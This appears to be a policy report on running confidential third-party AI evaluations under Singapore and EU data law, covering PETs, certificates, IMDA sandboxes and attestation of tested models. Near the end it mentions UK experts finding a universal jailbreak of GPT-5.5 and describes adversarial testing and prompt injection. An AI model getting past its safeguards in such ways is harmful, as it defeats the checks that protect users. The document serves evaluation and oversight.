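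PDPC's 2024 guidelines on AI cover testing directly. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2024) explains that companies generally need meaningful consent to use personal data for developing, testing or monitoring an AI system, but can instead rely on certain exceptions, including those for business improvement and research.

The business improvement exception suits the bank better. A company can use personal data without consent to improve its products if a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate and the company couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose with data that doesn't identify anyone. The bank can't use this exception if synthetic conversations would work just as well, so it should record why they wouldn't. The exception allows sharing only within a corporate group, so the bank can't use it to give the conversations to an outside company for that company's own purposes,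 but it can hire a contractor to work on its behalf.

The research exception is meant for work with a clear public benefit. Researchers can't use the results to make decisions about the people in the data, and anything they publish must not identify anyone. To disclose data to an outside researcher, the bank must also show that asking customers for consent is impracticable, which may be difficult if it has all their email addresses.

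On 20 July 2026, PDPC added guidelines on generative AI that are stricter about training than about testing. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a general notice that the company may use data for "new product development" is no longer enough to obtain consent for large-scale training or fine-tuning. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, the notice must state explicitly that the company will use the data to develop AI models. PDPC considers these notices most important for training and fine-tuning, but supports companies that choose to give them for other uses.

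A test that only produces grades doesn't change the model, so it probably doesn't need such a notice. But test data can easily end up being used for training. If the firm finds 120 bad answers and the developer fine-tunes the model on corrected versions of those conversations, the fine-tuning requires either consent based on a specific notice or an exception that covers training. The same applies if the firm uses the conversations to train its own grading model.

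The guidelines are advisory, but Rajah & Tann expect them to play a key role in deciding whether a company has broken the PDPA.

### The tester as a data intermediary

Under the PDPA, a data intermediary is an organisation that processes personal data on behalf of another. Its few direct duties are to protect the data, stop keeping it when there is no longer a reason to, and tell its client promptly about a breach. The bank remains responsible for everything else, as if it were processing the data itself.

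The Paris firm is a data intermediary as long as it only does what the bank hired it to do. If it copies the most interesting questions into a benchmark it sells to other clients, it is using the data for its own purpose and needs its own legal ground for that use.

The 2026 guidelines divide responsibility among model providers, system providers and system deployers. An outside tester doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles, so its position depends mainly on the Act's general rules. The bank is a system deployer. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), deployers are primarily responsible for choosing systems that meet their PDPA obligations. PDPC expects system providers to share information about their safeguards with deployers. Rajah & Tann say this information can include testing and performance metrics,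 so the bank could ask its chatbot supplier for existing test results before sending anyone 2,000 conversations.

If a customer asks to see their personal data, the bank also has to consider the copy in Paris. Rahmat Lim & Partners note that a data intermediary may help with such requests but has no duty to under the PDPA. The bank should therefore require this help in the contract. To answer a request, the bank can look up the customer's code and ask the firm for the matching conversations.

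If the firm uses another company's language model to grade some of the answers, that company also receives the conversations. According to DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026), which summarises the June draft of the guidelines, providers that run a model for others are data intermediaries. They must make reasonable security arrangements, and PDPC encourages them to document who has access to the data, where they store it and how long they keep it.

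### Sending the conversations to Paris

Before sending personal data abroad, a company in Singapore must make sure the recipient is legally bound to protect the data to a standard comparable to the PDPA's. This duty can come from the law of the recipient's country, a contract, binding rules within a corporate group, or certain certifications.

The GDPR gives the Paris firm extensive duties of its own, so this requirement should be fairly easy to meet. The bank will probably still use a contract, because it needs one to set out its instructions anyway. If the contract is the basis for the transfer, it must name the countries the data may go to. If the grading model runs in the United States, the contract must list both the United States and France.

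### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which processes it for the controller. The Paris firm is a processor, so it needs a written contract and the bank's instructions, but no separate legal basis for the test. The bank does not come under the GDPR merely by hiring a French company, though it might if it offers services to people in the EU.

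Returning the graded conversations to Singapore counts as a transfer out of the EU, even though they came from the bank. The EU has recognised the data protection laws of Japan and South Korea as adequate, but not Singapore's. Companies usually solve this with the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, which include a version for processors that send data back to a controller outside the EU.

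An independent research institute that chose its own questions and kept the data for its own study would be a controller, so it would need a legal basis, most likely legitimate interests. The institute would have to identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people in the conversations. Finding out whether a chatbot gives harmful advice is a good reason, but the institute would have trouble justifying the use of 200,000 conversations if 2,000 would be enough.

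Health information needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or an exception for research. It can easily turn up in a bank's chats when a customer explains a missed payment. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission has proposed letting AI providers and deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if no other data would work, and would have to delete the sensitive data afterwards. The EU's data protection authorities supported the idea in principle but had reservations about extending it beyond high-risk AI systems.

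### When a code replaces a name

The bank can link every code to a customer, but the Paris firm can't. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After winding up Banco Popular in 2017, it collected comments from former shareholders and creditors about compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to its contractor Deloitte. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the SRB had not mentioned Deloitte as a recipient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that it should have. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment.

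The Court held that pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because, as De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’* explains, a recipient's inability to identify anyone doesn't relieve the sender of its duty to inform people at the outset. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines both personal data and pseudonymisation identically.

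The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied the judgment in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Two of its examples closely resemble AI tests. In one, an online shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the shop's behalf. The shop can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency too. In the other, a hospital sends excerpts of patient records to an institute that does its own research and takes no instructions from the hospital. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients.

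On this view, the Paris firm holds personal data despite the codes, because it works for the bank. The EDPB reasons that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. A contractor might dispute this, since Deloitte was also a contractor and the Court still considered what Deloitte could find out.

The independent institute might hold anonymous data, but the conditions are strict. The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. The EDPB accepts contract terms only as a complement to technical measures, and doesn't treat a contractual promise as equivalent to a legal prohibition. It also cautions against arguing that the recipient has no motive to identify anyone. If the recipient could easily hire someone to do it, that also counts toward the chance of identification.

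The protection also has to work for every person in the dataset. If 1,990 customers can't be identified but ten revealed who they are by describing an unusual job or a well-known dispute, the whole file counts as personal data unless the institute handles those ten separately. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent identified most of the forum users in their sample for a few dollars each, so it would be hard to argue that free-text conversations are anonymous just because they contain codes.

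### A definition under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding its own version of this principle to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposed text, quoted in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person, even if someone who might receive it later could.

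The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that this went further than the Court had. They argued that data can become personal once an organisation makes it available to someone with the means to identify people. For example, the institute might be unable to identify any customers but plan to share the conversations with a company that can. Under the Commission's text, that plan alone would not make the conversations personal data for the institute, whereas under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a reasonably likely transfer makes them personal data for the institute as well as the company.

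EU governments have changed their position several times. A leaked draft from February dropped the new definition of personal data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A compromise text in September left the general definition alone but revised the proposed rules on pseudonymised data, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026). Under the revised rules, such data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October.

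That position keeps the definition and adds an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. If this became law, the Paris firm's duties would stay the same, but the independent institute would have a firmer basis for treating well-protected data as anonymous.

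The privacy group noyb considers the change much more significant. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb objects that user IDs, IP addresses and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Keeping the definition doesn't answer this objection, because the new article would affect how organisations apply the definition.

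The Council's text would also make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when using personal data for AI. According to noyb, the text would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest, so they would not need people's consent, though it refers to the existing right to object in specific cases. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's original proposal as subject to a standard balancing test and appropriate safeguards. A tester would benefit under either description, but much less if it still had to weigh the interests in each case.

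None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not adopted its position by late October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only after it does. The EDPB's guidelines may also change following the public consultation, which ran until 30 October.

### Whether a PET removes legal duties

Using a PET can take some data outside data protection law, but the organisation that holds the original records keeps most of its duties. Regulators in Singapore and Europe encourage the use of PETs but offer their users no general exemption. Singapore's PDPC encourages companies to anonymise their datasets as much as possible. White reports that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, called PETs "essential infrastructure for trusted and responsible data use" in a speech. The UK's data protection regulator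 has warned companies not to treat PETs as a complete solution, because companies must still use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently.

Suppose the bank runs the test in a secure enclave, so the cloud company can't read the conversations. Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation doesn't need to ask whether data is personal if it can't access the data and has no meaningful connection to anyone who can. The cloud company has such a connection because it works for the bank, so it would probably still count as a processor and need a contract. The enclave mainly helps it meet its duty to keep the data secure.

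Federated evaluation avoids the rules on overseas transfers for the conversations themselves, because they never leave the bank. The bank still needs permission to use them for a test. The developer may also have duties, even though it sees no records. The EDPB cites an earlier judgment in which the Court found that a party can be jointly responsible for personal data if it helps decide why and how the data is processed, even if it cannot access the data. A developer that decides which customers to test and what to record about them might therefore be jointly responsible.

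Synthetic conversations and statistics with added noise can be anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to trace them back to a person, but producing them from real conversations still uses personal data. Aggregate figures need checking too. The EDPB notes that some techniques can extract information about individuals from them, as with the 86-year-old man in the hospital's test set.

PETs can help more with transfers to countries whose authorities have broad powers to demand data. In recommendations from 2021, the EDPB accepted splitting data among processors in different countries as an effective safeguard, provided none of them could reconstruct it alone. Secure multi-party computation works this way. But where the recipient needs to read the data and the authorities' powers go too far, the EDPB could not think of any technical measure that would be enough. This limit would apply to sending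 conversations to human graders in such countries, because graders have to read them.

### Certificates that support a transfer

Some privacy certificates can serve as the legal basis for sending data abroad. The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (Global CBPR) system grew out of a scheme among Asia-Pacific economies. Its members include Singapore, Japan, South Korea, the United States, Canada and Australia. A company applies to an approved certifier (an "accountability agent"), which checks its privacy practices against a common set of requirements. A separate certificate, Privacy Recognition for Processors, covers companies that handle data on behalf of others.

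If the bank chose a tester in Tokyo with the certificate for processors, Singapore's rules would treat the tester as already under the required duty to protect the data. The bank would still need a contract to specify the work and when to delete the conversations, but not to justify the transfer. The certificate wouldn't help with the Paris firm, because France isn't a member.

TRUSTe became the first American certifier under the original Asia-Pacific scheme in 2013. The following year, it settled the Federal Trade Commission's case over missed annual checks. A certificate's legal effect therefore does not guarantee that the certifier is careful.

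Under Article 42 of the GDPR, a company can have particular processing operations certified, such as grading chatbot conversations, without certifying others, such as payroll. Under Article 46, a certificate can also support a transfer out of the EU if regulators have approved the scheme for that purpose and the recipient makes binding commitments to protect the data. Europrivacy became the first EU-wide GDPR certificate in 2022, but that approval did not cover transfers. A company relying on Europrivacy for a transfer must therefore check which version of the criteria the certificate covers and whether regulators have approved that version for transfers.

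| Certificate | What it covers | Who audits | Legal effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Trustmark (Singapore) | A whole organisation | Accredited certification bodies | None by itself |
| Global CBPR and Privacy Recognition for Processors | An organisation's privacy practices, as a controller or a processor | Approved accountability agents | Supports transfers where national law accepts it, as in Singapore; not accepted as a basis for transfers under the GDPR |
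| GDPR certificates, including Europrivacy | Particular processing operations | Accredited certification bodies or data protection authorities | Supports transfers out of the EU only if regulators have approved the scheme for them |
| PrivacyMark (Japan) | A whole organisation based in Japan | JIPDEC, the nonprofit that runs the scheme, and bodies it designates | None by itself |
| ISMS-P (South Korea) | Security and privacy management for a defined set of services | The Korea Internet & Security Agency and designated bodies | Can support a transfer out of South Korea to a certified recipient that also takes the required safeguards |

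The Korean certificate has legal effect because South Korea's law accepts it as a basis for sending data abroad. Other countries don't have to accept it. Singapore could similarly give its trustmark a role in transfers, but only for data leaving Singapore. A tester in Singapore that holds the trustmark would still need the EU's standard clauses, or another basis that the GDPR recognises, to receive records from a French hospital.

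### Weights and benchmark questions

These laws don't protect a company's secrets as such, and they usually don't cover model weights or benchmark questions, so developers and evaluators rely mainly on trade secret law and contracts. However, the EDPB has said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of that data from it.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished model weights should easily qualify. A private evaluator's questions should also qualify if clients pay for tests that use them, but a nonprofit might find it harder to show commercial value. Using an enclave would help either the developer or the evaluator prove that it took reasonable steps. Singapore has no equivalent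 statute and protects such information mainly through the law of confidence, which judges have developed case by case.

Trade secret law leaves gaps in AI testing that contracts need to fill. Under the directive, someone who lawfully has access to a product may study and test it to learn how it works, unless they have a duty not to. A developer that doesn't want an evaluator to work out a model's design from its answers should prohibit this in the contract. The evaluator needs a clause that bars the developer from training on the questions, keeping copies of them or passing them on. Without one, the two sides could disagree about whether sending the questions through the developer's interface created a duty to keep them secret.

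Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. If the developer's supplier leaks the questions and another AI company trains on them, the evaluator has no contract with that company. The evaluator might have a trade secret claim, but under the directive it would have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that someone had disclosed the questions unlawfully. A company that collected them in a large scrape of the web could plausibly say it didn't know.

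The evaluator would need evidence of a breach even for a claim against the developer. It can't inspect the training data, and a suspiciously high score might only mean that the model is good. The contract can give the evaluator a right to audit the developer's logs or set a fixed payment for a breach. A court can award money or order the developer to delete its copies, but it can't make the questions secret again.

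The directive also protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest. A tester who discovers that a developer has lied to a regulator about a dangerous model might be able to rely on this protection. A tester would take a much greater risk by publishing a merely disappointing result after signing a contract that gives the developer approval over publication.

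## Singapore's sandboxes for AI testing and privacy technology

A company in Singapore that wants an outsider to test its AI application can get government help in finding a tester and trying out privacy technology. It can also look for a tester with the Data Protection Trustmark. IMDA announced changes in these areas on 7 July 2025, in a press release summarised by Rahmat Lim & Partners. It turned a pilot for AI testing into an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A sandbox here is a programme in which companies try something new with a government agency's support. IMDA also introduced a guide to adopting PETs, based on lessons from its older PET Sandbox, and made the trustmark a national standard.

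| | Global AI Assurance Sandbox | PET Sandbox | Data Protection Trustmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Companies with a generative AI application, and specialist testers | Companies that want to use or share sensitive data, and suppliers of PETs | Organisations that handle personal data |
| What the government supplies | Introductions to testers, and testing guidelines | Introductions to suppliers, grants and advice on regulation | A standard, accreditation of the auditors and some grants |
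| What comes out | Test results for the company and a published case study | A pilot project and published case studies | A three-year certificate |

### The pilot of 2025

The AI testing programme began in February 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Pilot, run by IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. Sixteen testing firms took part, one of them only as an adviser. About half of the 33 participants were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions.

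The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. They included Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers and MIND Interview's software for screening job candidates. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff.

The testers examined whole applications, not just the language models inside them. A chatbot that looks up answers in a company's documents can fail even with an excellent model if it finds the wrong document. Deployers worried most about inaccurate output, which they named in 15 cases. Unsafe content and breaches of regulations or internal rules each came up in nine cases. Only three deployers named inappropriate disclosure of data.

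Most tests used a few hundred test cases each, though two firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. It also meant the public learned a lot about how the firms tested but very little about how well the applications performed.

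### Why test data was scarce

Finding or generating suitable test data was by far the most common difficulty, arising in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused problems in five cases. According to AI Verify Foundation, these rules restricted access to test data, system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives the model) and sometimes the application itself.

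Public benchmarks were little help in testing accuracy because none of them covers a company's internal documents. Most deployers also had few historical records, and they could not use live data during the pilot. Testers therefore often invented material, simulating unusual situations in ten cases and attacking the application with hostile prompts in seven.

PETs would not have solved the problem in all 13 cases, because they can help a company share records it already has, but many of these companies had no suitable records or had records without correct answers to grade against. The five cases with confidentiality problems are a better rough guide to where PETs might have helped.

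Testing for rare failures would require synthetic data even if companies could share every record they hold. For a failure that occurs 0.01 percent of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and few hospitals or banks could supply that many real records with correct answers attached. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000 prompts, but that many would give only a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

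### How three pairs handled confidential records

Changi General Hospital let its tester, the consulting firm SoftServe, use real records. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes an application that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, picks out eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital anonymised about 100 reports, and medical experts helped write down the correct answers. SoftServe then ran the test in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system with strict access controls.

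The testers checked the facts as well as the final recommendation. The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still recommended the right follow-up, because other facts in the report led to the same recommendation. The testers would have missed those errors if they had checked only the recommendations.

The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but they acknowledged that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones and suggested that 1,000 might be necessary. Even if the application had made no mistakes on 100 reports, its true error rate could still have been as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With no mistakes on 1,000 reports, that upper limit would fall to 0.3 percent.

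Standard Chartered used no real customers in its test of an application that drafts emails for staff to send to wealthy clients. *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes how the bank started with 20 synthetic customer profiles and two draft emails for each, then worked with its tester, PwC, to create more. Bank staff ran the tool on the bank's own systems and sent PwC the output. PwC also received the system prompts, which it used to make a checklist for grading the emails.

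Although the data contained no real customers, the two companies spent "a considerable amount of time" on risk reviews and contracts before they could start. They asked for clearer frameworks and precedents on issues such as access and data. Their experience suggests that removing personal data does not eliminate most of the paperwork, at least between two heavily regulated companies. The test itself also took an unusual amount of work, about 520 hours for PwC and about 100 for the bank.

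Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software to financial institutions, had no client data available for testing its assistant, FinMate. The testing firm Resaro instead used artificial alerts about suspicious activity, according to AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025). FinMate wrote 400 summaries from these alerts, 200 for ordinary English cases, 100 for Mandarin cases, and 100 for cases with deliberate faults such as negative ages. Resaro also asked the assistant's chatbot 300 questions, including attempts to obtain forbidden data.

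Because the alerts were artificial, Resaro knew the correct facts and could use software to check the amounts, dates and names in FinMate's summaries. This avoided much of the expert labelling that the hospital needed. But nobody could compare FinMate's performance on these alerts with its performance on a bank's real ones. Unlike the synthetic data in PDPC's guide, alerts made without real records can't leak a real customer's details, but there is less reason to expect them to resemble real cases.

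These three pairs used anonymisation, artificial data and ordinary access controls, but no enclave or encrypted computation. An enclave could not have hidden everything in most of the pilot's tests, because people reviewed the output in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the foundation's counts differ).

Some testers also did not want to publish much about their methods, particularly their adversarial prompts, and the foundation took this into account when it wrote the report.

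### The Sandbox since July 2025

The ongoing programme works much as the pilot did. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) sets out the terms. An application must use a large language model or one that also handles images or sound, must be live or heading for live use, and must add to what IMDA and the foundation know. Each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report.

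The Sandbox does not give participants regulatory approval or a software environment for the test, so each pair must decide where the test will run and who can see the data. Several pilot participants had trouble with these decisions.

IMDA has widened the programme to cover AI agents and risks such as data leakage and prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into material an AI system reads. Rahmat Lim & Partners add that sector regulators can use the Sandbox to try out their own testing guidelines.

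By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total includes the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026.

Several of the new applications deal with people in vulnerable positions. AIDX tested MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis and medication doses, and impress.ai brought an AI agent for hiring. *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* (Galvez, 2026) also identifies healthcare, minors and recruitment as sensitive areas. Real conversations would be especially useful for testing a chatbot like MangaChat,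 but a company would need a very good reason to show a child's messages to an outsider.

The foundation's recap describes the 13 applications and names their testers but gives no failure rates. It also covers a new AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Singapore announced on 18 May 2026 to recognise competent outside testers. Six firms have shown interest, including PwC, Resaro and AIDX. A bank could use accreditation to judge whether a testing firm knows how to test AI, which the trustmark doesn't show. But the programme's stated aims concern technical ability and confidence in AI, and don't mention how testers handle personal data.

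### What companies have tried in the PET Sandbox

IMDA and PDPC started the PET Sandbox in 2022. At the launch, IMDA invited projects on three business problems: identifying customers that business units have in common, learning more about customers' preferences, and making more data available for AI development. It later added a category for generative AI, as IMDA's *Privacy Enhancing Technology Sandboxes* explains.

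IMDA accepted 12 of 20 applications to its PETs Sandbox, according to an undated count in Datasphere Initiative's *Singapore’s IMDA PETs Sandbox*. Projects last six to nine months. Participants pay no fee and get no exemption from the law. Eleven organisations had completed projects by July 2026, according to DPEX Network's *A Recap of Singapore’s First Data Festival* (2026), which also describes two cases added to the sandbox that year.

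Mastercard tested an outside supplier's product that uses homomorphic encryption to share intelligence on financial crime between Singapore, the United States, India and the United Kingdom within existing regulations. With such a system, one bank could ask whether another had flagged an account without revealing which account.

Looking up an account takes far less computation than running a language model. Mastercard's project is therefore weak evidence that homomorphic encryption could protect a chatbot test, even if the product worked perfectly.

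Singapore General Hospital and A*STAR, a public research agency, joined the PET Sandbox in 2026. They used a secure enclave to analyse medical images in the cloud, and MLex's *Singapore launches new privacy-enhancing technology guides, expands PET Sandbox* (2026) describes the project as AI-powered medical imaging. Of the cases, this one is closest to an AI evaluation. If the hospital added doctors' diagnoses and a program to compare them with the AI's answers, it could use the same enclave to measure how often the AI was wrong.

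In the other case from 2026, the payments company Ant International used secure multi-party computation to check payments for risk without collecting its partners' sensitive data. For example, Ant could learn the total of its partners' risk scores for a payment without learning any individual score. In an earlier project, Ant trained a model on partners' data to predict which promotions would interest customers.

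The table lists other projects that IMDA describes.

| Organisation | Technology | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmaceutical company | Secure enclave | Build new data models from partners' records |
| Kajima, a construction company | Synthetic data | Reuse data about people in its buildings |
| Grab | Automatic labelling and anonymisation | Give faster access to the company's data |
| Meta, with Mozilla | Secure multi-party computation and differential privacy | Measure the results of online advertisements |
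| TikTok | PrivacyGo, an open-source tool | Measure the results of advertisements |
| SPH Media | Secure enclave | Show people relevant advertisements |

IMDA publishes a longer report on each project, but its summaries contain no speeds, costs or error rates. The most concrete result is that the pharmaceutical company obtained more data from its partners. DPEX Network and MLex give no measurements for the two newer cases either.

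### Using the adoption guide for an AI test

The PETs Adoption Guide is meant to help companies choose among these technologies. It includes a tool for matching a company's needs with suitable PETs and a checklist for implementing them. IMDA presented a draft of the guide in July 2025, with the checklist divided into steps before, during and after implementation. By January 2026, IMDA had launched the guide and was calling the tool the PETs Discovery Tool.

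Suppose a bank uses FinMate and wants Resaro to repeat its accuracy test on 400 real alerts. The questions below are illustrative and not quoted from the tool, but they match a need with a technology in the same way.

The bank would first ask what it needs to hide and from whom. The alerts contain customers' names and transactions, which Resaro should not see. FinMate already runs on the bank's systems in this example, so Tookitaki does not have to hand over anything new. Resaro may want to keep its grading code secret from the bank.

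The bank would then ask whether any outsider has to read the alerts. In the pilot, software extracted facts from FinMate's summaries and compared them with the correct ones, so the bank could use federated evaluation, running Resaro's code on its own machines and returning only the scores. Resaro extracted the facts with the help of a language model, which would also have to run inside the bank. Otherwise the bank would be sending its customers' details to another company.

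If Resaro insisted on hiding its code, it and the bank could use a secure enclave. Secure multi-party computation would be useful only if several banks wanted a combined score without revealing their own scores to one another. Homomorphic encryption would add a lot of computation for little benefit, since the records never leave the bank.

With the technology chosen, the bank could plan the work in the checklist's three phases.

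| Phase | Steps in the FinMate test |
|---|---|
| Before | Confirm that the bank may use the alerts for testing; agree which scores may leave; try the code on the artificial alerts from the pilot |
| During | Run the code on the real alerts; ask the bank's investigators to check a sample of the automatic grades |
| After | Delete temporary copies; compare the scores on real and artificial alerts; record the time and cost |

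The final comparison between artificial and real alerts could be more useful than the score itself. If FinMate got 95 percent of the facts right in artificial alerts and 94 percent in real ones, Tookitaki would have some reason to use artificial alerts for similar tests. If FinMate got only 80 percent right in real alerts, the pilot's test would have greatly overstated its accuracy.

The same plan would not work for Standard Chartered's emails, because human experts had to judge whether some of them were accurate. The bank could ask its own experts to do this, but it would then lose part of the independence it was paying PwC for.

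### PET Sandbox 2.0

IMDA launched a new version of the PET Sandbox on 21 July 2026. Galvez (2026) reports in *Singapore pushes PETs for trusted ASEAN data sharing* that the new version offers technical guidance, sector-specific support and grants. The original already offered grants, introductions to suppliers and help with regulation, so the main addition appears to be sector-specific support.

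The new version is part of an effort to promote PETs for sharing data across borders in Southeast Asia. IMDA is also working with other ASEAN governments on a regional report on PETs, due in early 2027, and is expanding its cooperation with the OECD.

Galvez does not mention AI testing among the aims. A testing project might still qualify, because IMDA's category for generative AI covers both developing and using models and applications. The bank with the FinMate alerts, for example, could argue that it needs the test before its investigators can rely on the assistant.

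### How far the programmes work together

The pilot's main report, the foundation's recap of the 2026 cases and IMDA's summaries of PET projects describe no AI evaluation that used a PET from the PET Sandbox or required a tester to hold the trustmark. The pilot report doesn't mention either programme. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did test a model inside an enclave, but that test was part of the Google DeepMind pilot and used OpenMined's software.

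PwC tested an internal chatbot for the bank UOB in the 2025 pilot, and both UOB and PwC's Singapore risk services business appear in the trustmark directory of July 2026. But the pilot report doesn't identify which PwC entity did the work or suggest that the mark influenced the choice.

The separation is partly deliberate. The pilot's rules limited it to technical testing and excluded checks on whether a company follows the right processes, which is what a trustmark auditor examines. The PET Sandbox began because companies wanted to learn more from their combined data. Several of its projects concern advertising, and others use partners' records to build models.

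Experience with building AI is only partly useful for testing it. A company that has trained a model on partners' data in an enclave will have learned how to set up the hardware and get legal approval. But a model builder usually wants as many records as possible, while Changi General Hospital's test used 100 reports that experts had carefully labelled. A tester also has to keep the records and answers out of the model's training data, and often needs to read individual failures to understand them, which an enclave that releases only a trained model or a total would not allow.

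Meta and Mozilla's advertising project may be easier to adapt. Their method combines records held by different companies and publishes totals with added noise. Several hospitals would need a similar method to publish a joint failure rate.

The three programmes would work well together in a single test. The AI Sandbox could introduce the bank to a tester, the PET Sandbox could help pay for an enclave, and a trustmark could help resolve some of the questions that slow down contracts like Standard Chartered's. The agencies involved are already closely linked. Denise Wong heads PDPC and is also the IMDA executive responsible for data innovation and protection. She spoke about AI testing in May 2026 and about PETs and data protection in July.

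Making the trustmark compulsory for testers would be a mistake. The scheme's 2021 rules barred companies with no presence in Singapore from applying, and about half of the pilot's participants were based elsewhere. IMDA could instead require the trustmark, or an equivalent foreign certificate, only when a tester will read real people's records. Under that rule, SoftServe would have needed certification for the hospital's reports if the anonymisation left patients identifiable, but Resaro would not have needed it for its artificial alerts.

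## What a confidential test cannot establish

Suppose the chemistry institute's test in a secure enclave goes perfectly. Nobody attacks the hardware, the developer never sees a question and the institute never sees the weights. The institute now has a score for one set of weights on a few hundred questions. A regulator who wants to know whether the company's chatbot is safe also needs, at least, some evidence that the chatbot runs on the same model.

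### The tested model and the one customers get

An attestation report describes the machine that ran the test. Customers' questions go to other machines, where the developer can change the model, its instructions or its safety filters at any time. These changes are often improvements, such as fixes for known weaknesses, but they can make a test result out of date.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public has only OpenAI's statement that the fix works.

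Enclaves could close this gap if customers' requests ran in them too. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed and prototyped such a system at the University of Cambridge (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The auditor and the developer send encrypted files to a new enclave, which runs the test and publishes a single overall score in a public log. A signed record ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. When the developer later loads a model into an enclave that serves customers, the enclave's software compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

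Each customer then receives the answer with a signed record that links it to the model, the question and the audit score. Customers could show these records to a regulator if the model did something the audit should have caught. The public log might also discourage selective reporting, because a developer that tested 27 variants would leave 27 scores in it.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves without a GPU, so the researchers chose a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and compressed it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic language.

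| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, is for the unprotected processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and at 1.84 tokens per second it would take nearly two minutes to write a 200-token answer. Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times on protected GPUs. Later measurements found that such GPUs lose at most about 39 percent of their speed, which would less than double the cost per token, so the estimate now looks too high.

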